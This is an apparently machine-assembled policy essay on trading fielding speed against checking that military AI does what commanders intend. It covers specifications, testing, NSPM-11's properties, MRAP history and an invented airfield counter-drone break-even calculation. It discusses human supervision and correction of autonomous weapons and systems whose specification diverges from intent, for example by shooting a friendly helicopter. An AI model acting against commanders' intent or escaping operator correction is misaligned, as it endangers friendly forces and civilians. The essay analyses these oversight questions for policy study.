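# Speed and safety in military AI: fielding systems quickly while checking that they do what commanders intend

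## What it means for a military system to do what its commander intended

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in video, steer unmanned vehicles, sort intelligence, recommend targets and, in some weapons, select a target and fire at it. Much of this software learns its behaviour from training data, and even its builders often cannot tell from the design how it will perform somewhere new. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, wants its units to have such systems sooner. Giving units a system for real use is usually called fielding. Under the department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, even a prototype counts as fielded once a unit has it for operations.

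Gathering evidence that a system does what its commander meant often takes longer than delivering the system. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, who told a conference in Tampa that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That standard is difficult mostly because it depends on what commanders intend.

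### What an order leaves out

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Subordinates rely on it when events have made their orders outdated. It is part of a leadership style called mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* gives NATO's definition of mission command as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". Prussian generals developed the practice in the nineteenth century, mainly because armies had become too fast and too spread out for one headquarters to run a battle. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied the German version, thought its secret lay "in what's unstated or not communicated to one another".

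Suppose the commander of an air base gives this order: *Protect the aircraft on this field from drones, so that we can keep flying through the weekend.*

A lieutenant who receives the order understands much that is not written in it. She will not fire at a friendly helicopter whose radio has failed. She will not close the airspace to make the shooting easier, because the second half of the order is about flying. She will try not to drop wreckage on the fuel store or the village beyond the fence. She will save some ammunition for Sunday, and if a ceasefire begins on Saturday night, she will call someone before she shoots. The commander wrote none of this down, partly because it would take too long and partly because he would not think of much of it until something went wrong.

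Intent-outcome alignment is the degree to which what a system brings about matches what the commander meant, including limits the commander took for granted, which software lacks unless its builders or users supply them. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define alignment similarly, saying that a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs should be consistent with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. Their definition stops at outputs, whereas intent-outcome alignment also covers what happens on the ground, because that is what the commander's order was about.

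Human subordinates also misread orders and sometimes break them, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats misalignment as "first and foremost a human/human problem". The fair comparison for a machine is a lieutenant under real working conditions, such as exhaustion after three nights of alarms.

### From intent to outcome

Somebody has to turn the commander's intent into a written specification. Engineers then build a system whose behaviour should meet that specification. In use, the outcome depends on both that behaviour and conditions such as a real enemy, bad weather and tired operators. Any of the three steps, from intent to specification, to behaviour, to outcome, can fail even if the others succeed.

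**Intent to specification.** For the air base, the specification might read: *engage any small, slow, low-flying object within three kilometres of the runway that sends no friendly identification code, and hit nine in ten.* A helicopter with a dead transponder may well fit that description as it comes in to land, so a system could meet the specification and still shoot it down. The specification also doesn't cover wreckage, ammunition or ceasefires. The commander wanted aircraft to keep flying, but the specification counts drones hit because hits are easier to count.

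A military system can behave in ways its specification rules out. A coding error or a faulty sensor can cause this in any machine, but learned software also has failures that depend on its surroundings. Browne and Bailey give the examples of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage, and a vision system that learned mostly from desert scenes and struggles in jungle. They argue that the standard scale for judging maturity, the nine technology readiness levels, does not capture these failures. A system can reach level 7, which means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

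**Behaviour to outcome.** A system may perform in combat exactly as it did in testing and still produce a bad result. The enemy may send cheap decoys until the launcher is empty, an allied squadron may arrive with different identification codes, or the operators may switch the system off after a week of false alarms. The Department of Defense's broad definition of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield, and it includes any inability to perform "as intended or designed". Under this wording, a weapon that works as designed but against its commander's intent has failed. A weapon that never fired would never hit friendly forces, but the definition expressly does not require that kind of safety.

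A commander's intent can also change after it has been written down. Browne and Bailey give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike, which must respect a ceasefire. The Department of Defense's directive partly addresses this problem. Under the directive, a weapon should complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and if it cannot, it should break off or get further input from the operator. Engineers can write limits on time and area as numbers, but it is much harder to do that for an intention such as not making villagers hate the troops.

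Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, so it covers the middle link of this chain. Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification also serves its intended purpose, so the tester must examine both the intent and the outcome. The air-base system that shoots down the silent helicopter passes verification but fails validation.

In developmental testing, builders and engineers look for faults and confirm that a design works, which mostly produces evidence for verification. In operational testing, ordinary users run the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it would work in war. These tests provide most of the evidence on that question available before real use, and they are often the first to reveal that the specification left something out. The two kinds of testing overlap, since a simulator session with an experienced pilot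 can expose a bad specification early and a field trial can turn up a coding error. The Department of Defense requires both, along with verification and validation, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes.

### Different systems break in different places

"Military AI" covers machines that have little in common. The Congressional Research Service notes that US definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the technology's sophistication. A crude device can therefore be an autonomous weapon while a very sophisticated one is not. The terms are still disputed, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

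Automated defences guard a ship or a fixed site against incoming missiles or drones. Many are what the Department of Defense calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, in which a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The task is narrow, so the specification can be fairly complete. The danger is that the system misidentifies a target and acts so fast that the supervisor has only a few seconds to notice.

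An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Supervised defences are one kind, and munitions that search a wide area are another. With these munitions, the situation may change between the commander's judgement at launch and the strike. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank.

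Decision-support systems rank, recommend or summarise for a human who decides. That person may catch the system's errors or accept them, particularly when short of time. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Operators may also trust a system too little, and Browne and Bailey note that an excellent targeting aid is useless if its operators distrust and ignore it. In both cases, testing the software alone reveals little about the outcome.

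The boundary between advising and acting is less firm than these definitions suggest. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can itself "select and engage" in the directive's sense. They want the definition to cover any such software, whether it sits inside a munition or directs a fleet of them. This seems right for software whose output goes straight to a weapon. The argument is weaker when the software produces a list that an officer actually examines, and Bondar and Mande themselves place the removal of the human operator in the near future. The distinction matters because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so a planning tool that gradually becomes a targeting system could fall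 outside the directive's testing rules.

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder to verify because they have no single job and so no single specification to check them against. Each request is a new statement of the user's intent, usually a hasty one. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models through a programme called GenAI.mil. A separate project develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The characteristic fault of language models is hallucination, in which they produce plausible but false information. The same model may draft a letter, where this fault is a nuisance, and summarise what is inside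 a building, where it could kill people.

### What NSPM-11 requires

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt has four properties by design, and it defines each one.

| Property | Definition | Link it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Specification to behaviour, in the expected conditions |
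| Robustness | The ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including some outside the intended operating conditions | Specification to behaviour, when conditions are not the expected ones |
| Steerability | The ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards a given set of objectives | Stated objectives to behaviour |
| Controllability | The ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it where necessary | Behaviour to outcome |

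No property in the table covers the first link. Steerability comes closest, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets it broadly. In his half of the commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that AI must be "steerable to the commander's intent". The definition itself is narrower because it assumes that someone has already turned the intent into a set of objectives, which they may have done badly. The air-base system could be reliable, robust and perfectly steerable while pursuing an objective that misstates what the commander intended.

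Controllability would help there if someone saw the mistake in time. A supervisor who watches a missile launch can prevent a second wrong engagement more easily than the first. Controllability is therefore much weaker for a defence that fires within seconds than for a planning tool whose output waits overnight for a signature.

The White House also calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification in the same paragraph as the four properties. But reliability is the only one of the four that appears among the qualities these measures must assure, which also include confidentiality and availability. An agency could read this as permission to demonstrate reliability and merely assert the other three. That would be an ungenerous reading, but programme offices have been known to read requirements that way when in a hurry.

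The Department of War's January strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly, while the White House, in NSPM-11, requires systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The conflict is less direct than these quotations suggest, because NSPM-11 also orders faster adoption, and Nguyen reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards. The January strategy never defines alignment. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, so anyone who fields a system accepts some imperfection. Neither document specifies how often a given system may act against its commander's intent, or how anyone would know how often it does.

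### The airfield example

An invented case makes it possible to put numbers on this. No such system exists, and the figures are round ones for easy arithmetic.

Ten airfields are waiting for a counter-drone system that would detect drones and shoot them down automatically, while an operator watches and can stop it. At each airfield, 100 friendly aircraft a day would come within the system's range. Each time an aircraft does so counts as one exposure, meaning an occasion on which the system could make the error in question, here firing at a friendly aircraft. The ten airfields would together have 1,000 exposures a day, or 30,000 in a thirty-day month.

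Without the system, drones destroy a total of two aircraft a month across the ten airfields. With it, they would destroy one, so the system saves one aircraft a month. A wrong engagement destroys one aircraft.

The case is invented, but the decision is familiar. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a revised text in November.

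The airfield system would also be fairly easy to approve under the 2023 directive. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from special review by three senior officials if they defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attack and target objects, not people. The requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But before development begins, the three officials also check whether a weapon's design accounts for risks to non-targets in line with the commander's intent. For the airfield system, that check would fall to the ordinary approval process.

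The arithmetic counts aircraft but not crews, treats a transport and a trainer as equal losses, and assumes that the enemy keeps attacking at the same rate after the system arrives. It also tracks only one of the limits the lieutenant understood without being told, and leaves out wreckage falling on the village.

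## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of failure

A counter-drone system can't defend against drones while it is still in testing, but if it is fielded too early, it may shoot down the aircraft it should protect. Whoever decides when to field a system needs at least a rough estimate of the size of both risks, which varies greatly between systems.

### The argument for speed

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War argues for fielding AI sooner as a general rule. It expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, won by whoever learns faster, which makes cycle time (the time from one version to the next) and adoption rates "decisive variables". It concludes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes Hegseth making the argument more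 briefly in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas: "Speed wins; speed dominates." Hegseth added that the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks. That view is partly justified, since a delay can kill people.

Whether military AI is a race depends partly on facts about what rivals are building and how much a lead of a few months would help in a war. The department points to the pace of commercial AI and to its own data from two decades of operations, but it cites no study or figure about rivals or the benefit of a lead. Directives rarely have footnotes, so this is not a serious fault, but readers have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

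There is some evidence that learning speed matters, much of it from Ukraine. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders. Developers changed the software while units were using it in combat, and updates arrived in days, not months. Kreps concludes that speed is necessary for an advantage but not sufficient. One reason is that an army learns from a new version only if it notices what that version got wrong. For example, a unit that shoots down its own drone and records it as an enemy drone learns something false, however quickly it completes the cycle.

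Even if military AI is a race and learning speed decides it, the conclusion about alignment does not follow, because a particular delay could do less harm than a particular failure. Which is worse depends on how many lives would be lost in a month of waiting, how often the system would fail and how bad each failure would be. The strategy covers both office assistants and agents that help to choose targets, and these numbers almost certainly differ between the two. The conclusion also contains a value judgement, because data cannot determine how to weigh a soldier whom a late system would have saved against a villager whom a hasty one kills.

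### The trucks that went to Iraq

The best historical case for speed is the Mine-Resistant Ambush-Protected vehicle, or MRAP, a tall armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. As of July 2008, roadside bombs accounted for about 75 per cent of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many American troops faced them in Humvees, which are lighter and flat-bottomed.

*Defense Acquisitions*, Michael Sullivan's 2009 testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, gives the timetable. Marine commanders urgently requested better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps chose Humvees with extra armour, but its commanders kept asking for something stronger for another eighteen months. It signed a first contract for mine-resistant ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles in November 2006. Production began in February 2007 with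 ten vehicles, testing of the competing designs began in March, and in May Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the department's highest-priority purchase. The first units had a usable capability in October 2007, about 33 months after the request. Manufacturers had built 6,935 vehicles by March 2008 and 16,204 by July 2009.

The department moved extremely fast once it was in a hurry, but the most damaging delay came earlier, while it was still deciding. Of the 33 months, 21 had passed before anyone signed a contract. The test programme had not yet begun, so testing cannot explain that part of the wait. Vanden Brook (2011), in *Gates*, reported that the department's inspector general blamed officials who had mishandled the 2005 request.

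GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes the shortcuts the department took. The department set minimal requirements, bought existing designs, and gave contracts to nine manufacturers at once, with at least four vehicles from each for testing. It then overlapped production, testing and fielding, ordering thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. The official who approved production had nevertheless ordered the programme not to skip any mandatory step. Early tests concentrated on whether the crew would survive a blast, and tests of endurance, lightning and decontamination came later.

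That order of testing let the department field the trucks early, which meant finding many of their faults afterwards. Most passed the first blast tests, but every manufacturer's vehicles had problems with reliability, handling or safety. Some faults required design changes, which could mean refitting thousands of trucks already delivered. Two manufacturers delivered more than 100 vehicles between them that never went into service as MRAPs. The trucks also performed poorly off-road, and the department later bought a different version for Afghanistan. *The Great MRAP Debate* (Breaking Defense, 2012), by a journalist who survived a bomb in one of the trucks, describes mechanics at Bagram who lost a special nut while changing an oil pan. The truck sat idle for weeks until a replacement arrived.

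These drawbacks were tolerable in a vehicle that kept its crew alive, and there was already some evidence that it would. According to Joint Base Charleston, 65 MRAPs were in use in Iraq when Gates took an interest, and he had read that no Marine had died in 300 bomb attacks on them. So the department was buying more of a vehicle that had already worked in the same war.

Sullivan thinks simple requirements and mature technology could speed up other programmes, but not every programme can have top priority and nearly unlimited money. AI programmes often lack even the mature technology. A steel hull that survives a blast in Maryland will probably survive the same blast in Iraq, but learned software that works in one setting may not work in another. The consequences of failure also differ. An MRAP whose armour failed would mostly have left its crew exposed to a danger they already faced, whereas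 a counter-drone system that fails can destroy an aircraft that would otherwise have landed safely.

### How many lives the MRAPs saved

Estimates of the benefit began before most of the trucks were built. In the Congressional Record (2007), a speaker in the Senate claims that MRAPs would have saved between 207 and 247 of the 309 Americans killed by roadside bombs that year. Four years later, the programme office estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. It based this on the number of attacks and the number of people in each vehicle, but Vanden Brook found that the details were classified. The Afghanistan figure looks odd because only 1,526 American service members had died there from all causes up to June 2011, so the estimate implies that the total without MRAPs would have been about twenty times higher.

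*Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that in 2012 a senior Pentagon official called the 40,000 figure overstated, and that the new figure for Afghanistan was a little over 2,000. Gates, who had left office by then, said that nobody could know the number of lives saved, but that there was "absolutely no question" that it was in the thousands.

Another way to measure the benefit is to compare deaths when bombs hit each kind of vehicle. Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had lobbied the Marine Corps to buy MRAPs, told Breaking Defense that in Iraq four or five soldiers died in armoured Humvees for every one who died in an MRAP in similar attacks. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, said that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion. This could be literally true only if at most one in 14 people in Humvees survived explosions,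 so he presumably meant that troops in MRAPs were much less likely to die.

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan doubted that the trucks had reduced deaths much. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), they compared units' casualties as they moved from light vehicles to medium armour, and then to heavy armour such as MRAPs. Medium armour saved lives in infantry units at a cost they considered reasonable, mostly below $7.5 million per life. Replacing medium armour with heavy armour did not appreciably reduce deaths further.

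Gayl objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan had ignored technical evidence about the armour and used limited data. In their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), they accept that a soldier is safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off. But they argue that comparing attacks leaves out how people respond to the vehicle. Insurgents may turn to soldiers on foot, and soldiers who feel safer may take more risks. Armoured and cavalry units that received the heavy trucks used them more and used vehicles with greater firepower, such as tanks, less. Rohlfs and Sullivan therefore counted all of a unit's deaths, whatever the cause.

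The blast tests measured whether the crew survived, whereas commanders wanted fewer of their people to die. Rohlfs and Sullivan measured something closer to what commanders wanted, but their vehicle data were patchy. The data included about a third of a typical sampled unit's vehicles, and the economists had to estimate how to weight these. Their method also adjusted for changes that affected all units in the same province and month. This sensibly avoids crediting MRAPs with a general decline in fighting, but it could also hide a real benefit. Gayl argued that MRAPs used up the insurgents' stocks of bombs and led to fewer attacks. If so, units without MRAPs would have benefited too, and a comparison between units would miss that benefit.

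The department had spent about $45 billion on MRAPs by 2012. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, the trucks would have had to save 6,000 lives to justify that spending, before counting running costs or the many limbs they saved. The lowered estimate for Afghanistan is well short of 6,000, although it leaves out Iraq. The case for sending the trucks sooner is stronger than the case for buying so many, because the Marines originally asked for only 1,169, which would have gone to units in heavy danger.

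### Why weapons arrive late

Slow development is still expensive, and it helps adversaries. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) puts the average time for a major US weapons programme to deliver a first usable capability at just over 12 years. Programmes that have already delivered took about 11. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion in spending.

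GAO lists immature technology, software faults and poor test results among the causes of delay. Skipping a test that finds a fault might save time, but the system would be delivered with the fault still in it. GAO also looked at a faster purchasing route that programmes should complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on it began with immature technologies, and many of these struggled to have them ready in time. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies, reached full production within five years. As with the MRAP, the time saved came mainly from choosing something that was nearly ready. However, most of GAO's programmes are ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, so the 12-year average is weak evidence about how long an AI system should take.

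Ukraine's experience suggests that delay can also leave a system out of date by the time it arrives. Updates to Delta in days show how fast an army at war can change its software, but not how quickly an old version loses its value, which a commander would need to know. Suppose, as an invented example, that the airfield system would save three aircraft in its first three months, but the enemy keeps changing its drones so that the benefit halves every three months after that. The total would be 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or six aircraft. If the enemy makes these changes whether or not the system is in service, a three-month delay would lose half of the total. If the benefit instead stayed constant for five years, the same delay would lose only a twentieth.

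As the benefit halves, the system also has to make fewer mistakes to be worth keeping, so a design that was worth using in January could be doing net harm by summer even if its behaviour has not changed.

### What people get wrong

While a system is delayed, people keep making the decisions, and they make mistakes. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Kreps reports that investigators concluded the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Although it worked as designed, the system did not give its crew what they needed. That failure is as much a part of the case as the human error, which some accounts say a machine would have avoided.

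Supporters of military AI also cite a claim that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties by US forces in the Afghanistan incidents examined. If this is right, it is a serious point in their favour, because AI might help troops tell farmers from fighters. But we cannot work out from this share how often troops misidentify people without knowing how many decisions to fire they made. Suppose that 100 decisions to fire harmed civilians, 50 of them through misidentification. If troops made 10,000 decisions to fire altogether, they misidentified someone in 1 out of 200. If they made a million, the rate was 1 in 20,000. A machine that misidentifies someone once in 1,000 decisions would make a fifth as many of these errors as the troops in the first case, but 20 times as many in the second.

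Better software would not necessarily remove the misidentifications either. Some may come from a blurred video feed or a bad tip, which would cause errors in a machine too. Machines' errors can also be more alike than people's, because a flaw in shared software is present at all ten airfields at once, while an exhausted lieutenant endangers only one.

A fair comparison would give people and software the same cases under the same conditions and count the errors of each, including the errors people make when the software advises them.

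### The break-even for the airfields

The airfield system saves one aircraft a month over 30,000 exposures. It does more good than harm only if

error rate < aircraft saved per month ÷ (exposures per month × cost of one error, in aircraft).

If the system saves one aircraft a month and each error destroys a friendly one, it must fire wrongly fewer than once in 30,000 exposures to save more aircraft than it destroys. A system that made the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time would destroy three friendly aircraft a month while saving one.

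The table changes the assumptions one or two at a time.

| Situation | Aircraft saved a month | Exposures a month | Cost of one error, in aircraft | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Five times as many drone losses to prevent | 5 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Very few attacks | 0.1 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Errors hit full transport aircraft | 1 | 30,000 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 |
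| More attacks and full transports | 5 | 30,000 | 10 | 1 in 60,000 |
| System on only during drone warnings | 0.9 | 3,000 | 1 | About 1 in 3,300 |

A system with a given error rate can therefore be right for an airfield under heavy attack but wrong for a quiet one. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable in the second row and unacceptable in the first. A greater threat does justify accepting more errors, so the argument for speed is right on this point. Because the acceptable error rate depends on the threat, a single rule for a whole department is a bad idea.

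The last row is the most useful to a commander. Keeping the system off except during warnings loses a tenth of the benefit but removes nine-tenths of the chances to make a mistake. This makes the system easier to justify without any improvement to the software, because the benefit for each chance of a mistake rises about ninefold.

The break-even rate also depends on whether the system replaces people who make the same mistake. Suppose it would replace gunners who shoot down one friendly aircraft every two months, or 1 in 60,000 exposures. Replacing them saves another half an aircraft a month, so the system breaks even at 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 30,000. If the gunners stay and work beside the system, the break-even rate remains 1 in 30,000.

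All of this assumes a known error rate, but before fielding, the commander usually doesn't know it and has to weigh the losses from delay against the value of finding out. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, which means a net loss of two aircraft a month, or 1 in 100,000, which means a net gain of 0.7. Fielding the system at once and keeping it in use for a year, whatever the rate, would lose an average of 7.8 aircraft. Testing for three months, then fielding only if the rate is the lower one, would save an average of 3.15 over the same year. Fielding at once and withdrawing after a month if the rate is the higher one would save an average of 3.2, slightly more than testing first.

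So learning from use can compete with testing, as the Department of War hopes, but in this example only when users recognise a bad system within about a month and switch it off. If they take two months, the average saving falls to 2.2 aircraft and testing first is clearly better. Learning from use also puts crews at risk, since they are aboard the aircraft that are lost. Real tests and real use both leave some doubt about the rate, and measuring a rate this low takes a great many exposures.

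The arithmetic becomes much less helpful when an error could start a war. Suppose one of the airfields lies near a neutral country's air routes, and a war would do as much harm as losing 10,000 aircraft. If one wrong engagement in 1,000 led to war, each error would do as much harm on average as losing 11 aircraft, and the break-even rate would be 1 in 330,000. If one in 100 did, the break-even rate would be about 1 in 3 million. If one in 100,000 did, it would be 1 in 33,000, almost the same as in the original example. Nobody has the data to tell which of these chances is right, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess.

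Delay can carry the same sort of risk. If each month without the system added a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing an equally damaging war, the system's monthly benefit would double, and the original break-even chance would rise to 1 in 15,000. Talk of a race is largely a claim about this risk, and it is just as hard to check. A commander who cannot estimate either chance can still make the worst error less likely, for example by forbidding automatic fire towards the neutral country's air routes. This ban would give up some protection on one side of one airfield, and it can start on the first day.

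## Whether faster fielding calls for closer alignment

In the airfield calculation, a bigger threat made a higher error rate acceptable. One can also argue nearly the opposite, that an army fielding systems quickly needs them to follow its commanders' intent more closely than a slower army does. This argument has four premises: operators of fast systems have less time to correct an error, units that share software also share its faults, frequent new versions leave less time to learn from each one, and commanders refuse tools they do not trust.

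"Speed" here can mean how soon an army gets a system to its units or how fast the system acts. A gun that fires two seconds after detecting a drone would fire just as quickly if engineers had tested it for ten years before fielding it. The premise about correcting errors mainly concerns how fast a system acts, while the other premises mainly concern how soon it arrives and how often it changes.

### Less time to correct an error

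In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues for machines that act quickly. He asks how a base could stop a drone swarm if people react too slowly, or a hypersonic missile if they have 90 seconds to respond. But people who are too slow to stop the missile are probably also too slow to correct the machine's mistakes, so the machine has to act correctly without their help.

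How much better it must be depends on how many errors an operator would otherwise have stopped:

acceptable rate of wrong decisions = break-even error rate ÷ share of wrong decisions that the operator misses.

At the airfields, the break-even rate is one friendly aircraft destroyed in 30,000 exposures. If the operator stops nine in ten wrong engagements, the software can decide wrongly once in 3,000 exposures. If the operator stops none, it can do so only once in 30,000. (This assumes that the operator never stops a correct engagement.)

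The acceptable error rate also depends on the threat. Suppose an operator stops four in five wrong engagements on a quiet day but none during a heavy attack, when the system has five times as many losses to prevent. The software can then be allowed one error in 6,000 exposures in both cases, because the greater need exactly offsets the lost supervision. With other numbers, either could outweigh the other. So the premise is right about fast machines, but it doesn't show that urgently needed ones always require a stricter standard. Fielding a system sooner makes the problem worse only if it also leaves operators with less training or more automation bias.

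### The same fault at ten airfields

Suppose any new counter-drone design has a one in ten chance of containing a serious fault. If ten airfields buy ten unrelated designs, on average one will have a faulty system. If they all buy the same design, the average is still one, but there is now a one in ten chance that all ten are faulty. Sharing a design is therefore worse only if ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one. In a war they might, because aircraft would have no safe airfield to divert to and an enemy who found the flaw could exploit it at all ten.

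Sharing also helps users find faults sooner, because more of them are using the system. If the system fires wrongly once in 10,000 exposures, the ten airfields will see the first wrong engagement after about ten days on average, whereas a single airfield would wait about 100. Either way, the users lose one aircraft to the first error. But if they take another month to recognise the fault and switch the system off, ten airfields will lose three more aircraft on average, compared with 0.3 for a single airfield.

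Starting at one airfield limits that loss, but if the system turns out to be good, the other nine will have lost about three aircraft to drones during the 100 days. A quick way of switching the system off everywhere would help without those aircraft being lost, so the premise supports being able to stop quickly.

Cameron Stanley, who runs the Department of Defense's AI office, says in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* that up to two million people a week use GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used any AI in the department before. When so many people share the same software, one flaw could affect all of them. Using models from several companies reduces this danger, as long as the models don't share the flaw.

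### Less time between versions

The Department of War wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The airfields have 30,000 exposures in that time. A fault that appears once in 100 exposures would occur about ten times a day, and engineers could correct it in the next version. A fault that appears once in 30,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing that month. The record from one version is useful for judging the next only to the extent that the two behave alike.

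Frequent releases therefore make common faults easier to fix but rare ones harder to learn about, which suits an office assistant much better than a weapon. The army knows less about how a frequently changed weapon behaves than about a stable one, so it has to get more of its evidence before each release. This doesn't mean that the frequently changed weapon needs to behave better.

### Whether commanders refuse what they do not trust

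The argument about trust comes from *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Jordan Kane spent nine years advising Congress and the Departments of Defense and State, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its barriers to AI, but that it lacks the capacity to evaluate what it buys, including engineers, computing power and independent tests.

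Kane and Chaudhry argue that this capacity would speed up adoption. A language model's reliability varies greatly from task to task, and if nobody has identified where it fails, operators discover the failures themselves and start to bypass it. Commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust. Kane and Chaudhry expect that without such tests, AI will remain confined to a handful of early-adopter offices.

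The evidence for this is mixed. GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users after about two months, according to DefenseScoop, but they mostly used it for research, documents and spreadsheets, where mistakes do little harm. The war against Iran fits the argument less well. By Kane and Chaudhry's own account, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the latest public test of Maven, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may well have improved since then, but commanders used it without a newer public test.

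Kane and Chaudhry also worry that fluent, precise recommendations will make operators too deferential, which is the opposite of refusing to use them. Both could happen, for instance if officers trust a tool too much until it fails badly and too little afterwards. It is more plausible that good evaluation would help commanders trust the tools that deserve it than that commanders refuse all others. But Kane and Chaudhry do not compare how quickly units adopt tested and untested tools, so it is unclear how much time evaluation would save.

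### The case for using systems before they are proven

Supporters of speed reply that people find a system's faults by using it. The Department of War wants to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a similar effort already under way in Ukraine, called Test in Ukraine, in which foreign companies try out their weapons at the front. The head of Brave1, the government-backed body that runs it, says that companies get expert feedback almost at once and need not wait months for testing permits. Testing at the front is a serious advantage because no test range can fully imitate a real enemy.

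Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, doubts that armies usually get good feedback, because they often cannot tell what they hit, people tend to see what they expect, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. How much this matters depends on the system. If the airfield system destroys a friendly aircraft, the wreckage and missing crew are evidence of the mistake, but when a planning tool recommends the wrong building, the strike may be recorded as a success.

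Supporters also point out, correctly, that complete assurance is unattainable. That is a fair complaint against reviewers who keep asking for more evidence without naming an error rate they would accept, but meeting a break-even rate of 1 in 30,000 does not require complete assurance.

The complaint about paperwork is stronger. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Palantir executive Shyam Sankar blames thousands of internal rules for delays. His company built Maven, so he has an interest in faster purchases, but critics of the strategy agree with much of his complaint. Kane and Chaudhry report that getting permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that the version under review is often obsolete by then. They would grant this permission provisionally and keep monitoring the software, but would retain a strict, separate test of whether it does what the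 vendor claims.

Shortening the network review seems the right way to save time, since a long review does not help the airfield system recognise a helicopter. It carries some risk, because an enemy who breaks into a weapon can also make it act against its commander's intent.

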